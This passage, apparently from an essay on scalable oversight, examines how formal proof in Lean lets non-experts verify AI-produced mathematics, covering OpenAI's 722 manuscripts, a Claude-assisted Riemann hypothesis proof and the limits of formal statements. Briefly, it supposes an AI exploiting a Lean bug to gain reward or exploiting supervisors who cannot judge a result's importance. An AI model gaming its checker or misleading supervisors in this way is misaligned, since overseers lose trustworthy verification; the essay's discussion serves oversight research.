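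They also had to check whether a correct answer was new. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) counts four problems that Aletheia solved by itself and nine for which it helped find existing solutions in obscure papers. Checking this takes knowledge of the field, so a layperson could not have done it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoided most of this grading in a test on 68 open problems. People chose the problems in advance for their interest and difficulty, each attempt had a budget of $300, and a computer checked a formal version of every solution. People still have to select good problems and understand the solutions.

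### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, far more than experts could grade in the usual way. They covered 372 groups of related results, all from an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that an average result took the equivalent of three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. One specialist checking a manuscript a week would need nearly 14 years to get through them all. About 42 percent of the main results had a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument.

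OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within about a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that paper. Fourteen more needed revisions. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found these problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with spotting the sign error. Liu reports that his own team's checking tool found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, though not every mistake invalidates a proof.

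Mathematicians had confirmed only part of the collection by late November. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the manuscripts to prove correct or repairable but thought some contained errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

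Some experts reacted to the unverified manuscripts much as a layperson reacts to an unfamiliar expert. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had sent them to him. Hector Pasten noticed that the ones he read cited other people's work better. Writing style and citations are the kind of indirect evidence that Goldman's novice relies on. These mathematicians could have checked many of the arguments given enough time, so the gap they faced was partly due to the volume of material.

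### How formal proof helps the weaker party

Some mathematical answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. In August 2026 a team assisted by Anthropic's Claude announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668, the smallest size for which nobody had known one. This is a 668-by-668 grid in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows match in exactly half their positions. A schoolchild could compare two rows, and a simple program can compare all 222,778 pairs, so people can verify the grid without knowing how the team found it.

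Most theorems have no such simple test, but a formal proof gives them one. Its author states the theorem in a precise language and writes out steps, each of which must follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result by a fixed rule. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, which takes no mathematical insight. If the rules are sound and the kernel applies them correctly, it won't accept a proof of a false theorem, however clever the author. An author also can't hide a flaw in a long argument, as dishonest debaters did in the physics debates, because the kernel checks the whole argument.

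Mathematicians used this method to check the work of people with more expertise before they used it on AI. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had doubts about a difficult proof of his own and challenged others to formalise it. According to slides published by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. The team were skilled mathematicians, but Scholze knew the subject better than they did.

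The method then worked across a much larger gap. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge does not yet understand all the arguments.

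A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct. Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints in English, describes their precautions. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Several checking programs, written in different languages, accepted the proof, so it is unlikely to have passed because of a bug in one of them. The programs checked an exported copy that could not execute any malicious code hidden in the original.

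These precautions would also matter if an AI were trying to deceive its supervisors. A system rewarded for every proof that Lean accepts could learn to exploit a bug in Lean, just as a system trained on human ratings can learn to exploit the raters. But programmers can replace the kernel, compare it with others and prove things about it, none of which they can do with a human judge.

With Commelin's project and the Riemann proof, success at a small gap predicted success at a large one, because the checker's work depends on the length of the proof and not on its author's ability. A layperson who runs the checker on the Riemann proof learns that it is valid just as surely as a number theorist does. The case therefore does not support experiments in which people have to weigh an expert's arguments.

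### What formal proof leaves to people

The layperson would still not know what the 17 million lines had proved. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement used in the November check came from Mathlib, not from Claude. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, and other experts had examined it. They could examine it because a statement is far shorter than its proof and they already knew which question they wanted answered.

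A formal statement can look right and still be subtly wrong. For example, it is true that every even prime greater than two is a perfect square, but only because no such prime exists. Similarly, a theorem can have a valid proof but be useless because nothing satisfies its conditions. If Aletheia had also written the formal statements for its 50 answers that were technically correct but missed the point, a proof checker could have approved all of them.

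A similar problem affected one of OpenAI's best-known results, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The company released it in September 2026 with a Lean version of about 230,000 lines. Liu notes that the proof concerned equations with an outside force added, rather than the unforced equations of the Millennium Prize problem, and that critics disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably does solve the problem, but not in the way the paper describes. Readers who trusted the paper because of the Lean proof were therefore relying on an argument that the computer had not checked.

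It is therefore safest for people to write the statement before they see the proof. This becomes difficult if AI also chooses the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected that some of the very specific questions answered in OpenAI's manuscripts came from the model rather than from anyone at the company. In that case, experts would have to interpret an unfamiliar statement as well as check its proof, and they might lack the concepts to do so.

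People also have to decide whether a result matters. In July 2026 Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about certain functions, in three dimensions and above. Other people verified it within a day. Liu says that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which remains open. Someone who knew only that a famous conjecture had been disproved would have overestimated the result's contribution. A kernel can't judge a result's importance, and an AI trying to impress people could take advantage of those who can't judge it either.

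### Fields without formal proof

Software is the most natural extension, because a program is already written in a formal language. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura, the chief architect of the Lean language, describes how a general-purpose AI translated a widely used compression library into Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. Compression suits this treatment well because one essential requirement, that decompressing a compressed file must return the original, is easy to state. The client in Zhou and colleagues' study who wanted a website but couldn't specify it would gain much less, because a proof can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification includes everything the client would have wanted.

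Outside software and mathematics, most disputes are about premises. If an AI recommends a drug dose, a formal proof could show that the dose follows from a published formula and the patient's weight and kidney function, but not that the kidney measurement was accurate or that the formula suits a patient unlike those in the original trials. A supervisor would still benefit, because she could stop checking the arithmetic and concentrate on the assumptions. But she might trust the assumptions too much because they came with a proof.

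The same difficulty is more severe for claims about whether an AI is safe. To prove that a system will never harm anyone, researchers would need a formal definition of harm and an accurate model of the people and institutions the system affects, and they have neither. They may be able to prove narrower claims, such as that a program never sends data outside a certain network, if the hardware behaves as the model assumes. For other claims, a supervisor has to decide whether to believe an argument that no proof checker can verify. Experiments with non-experts try to reproduce this situation.
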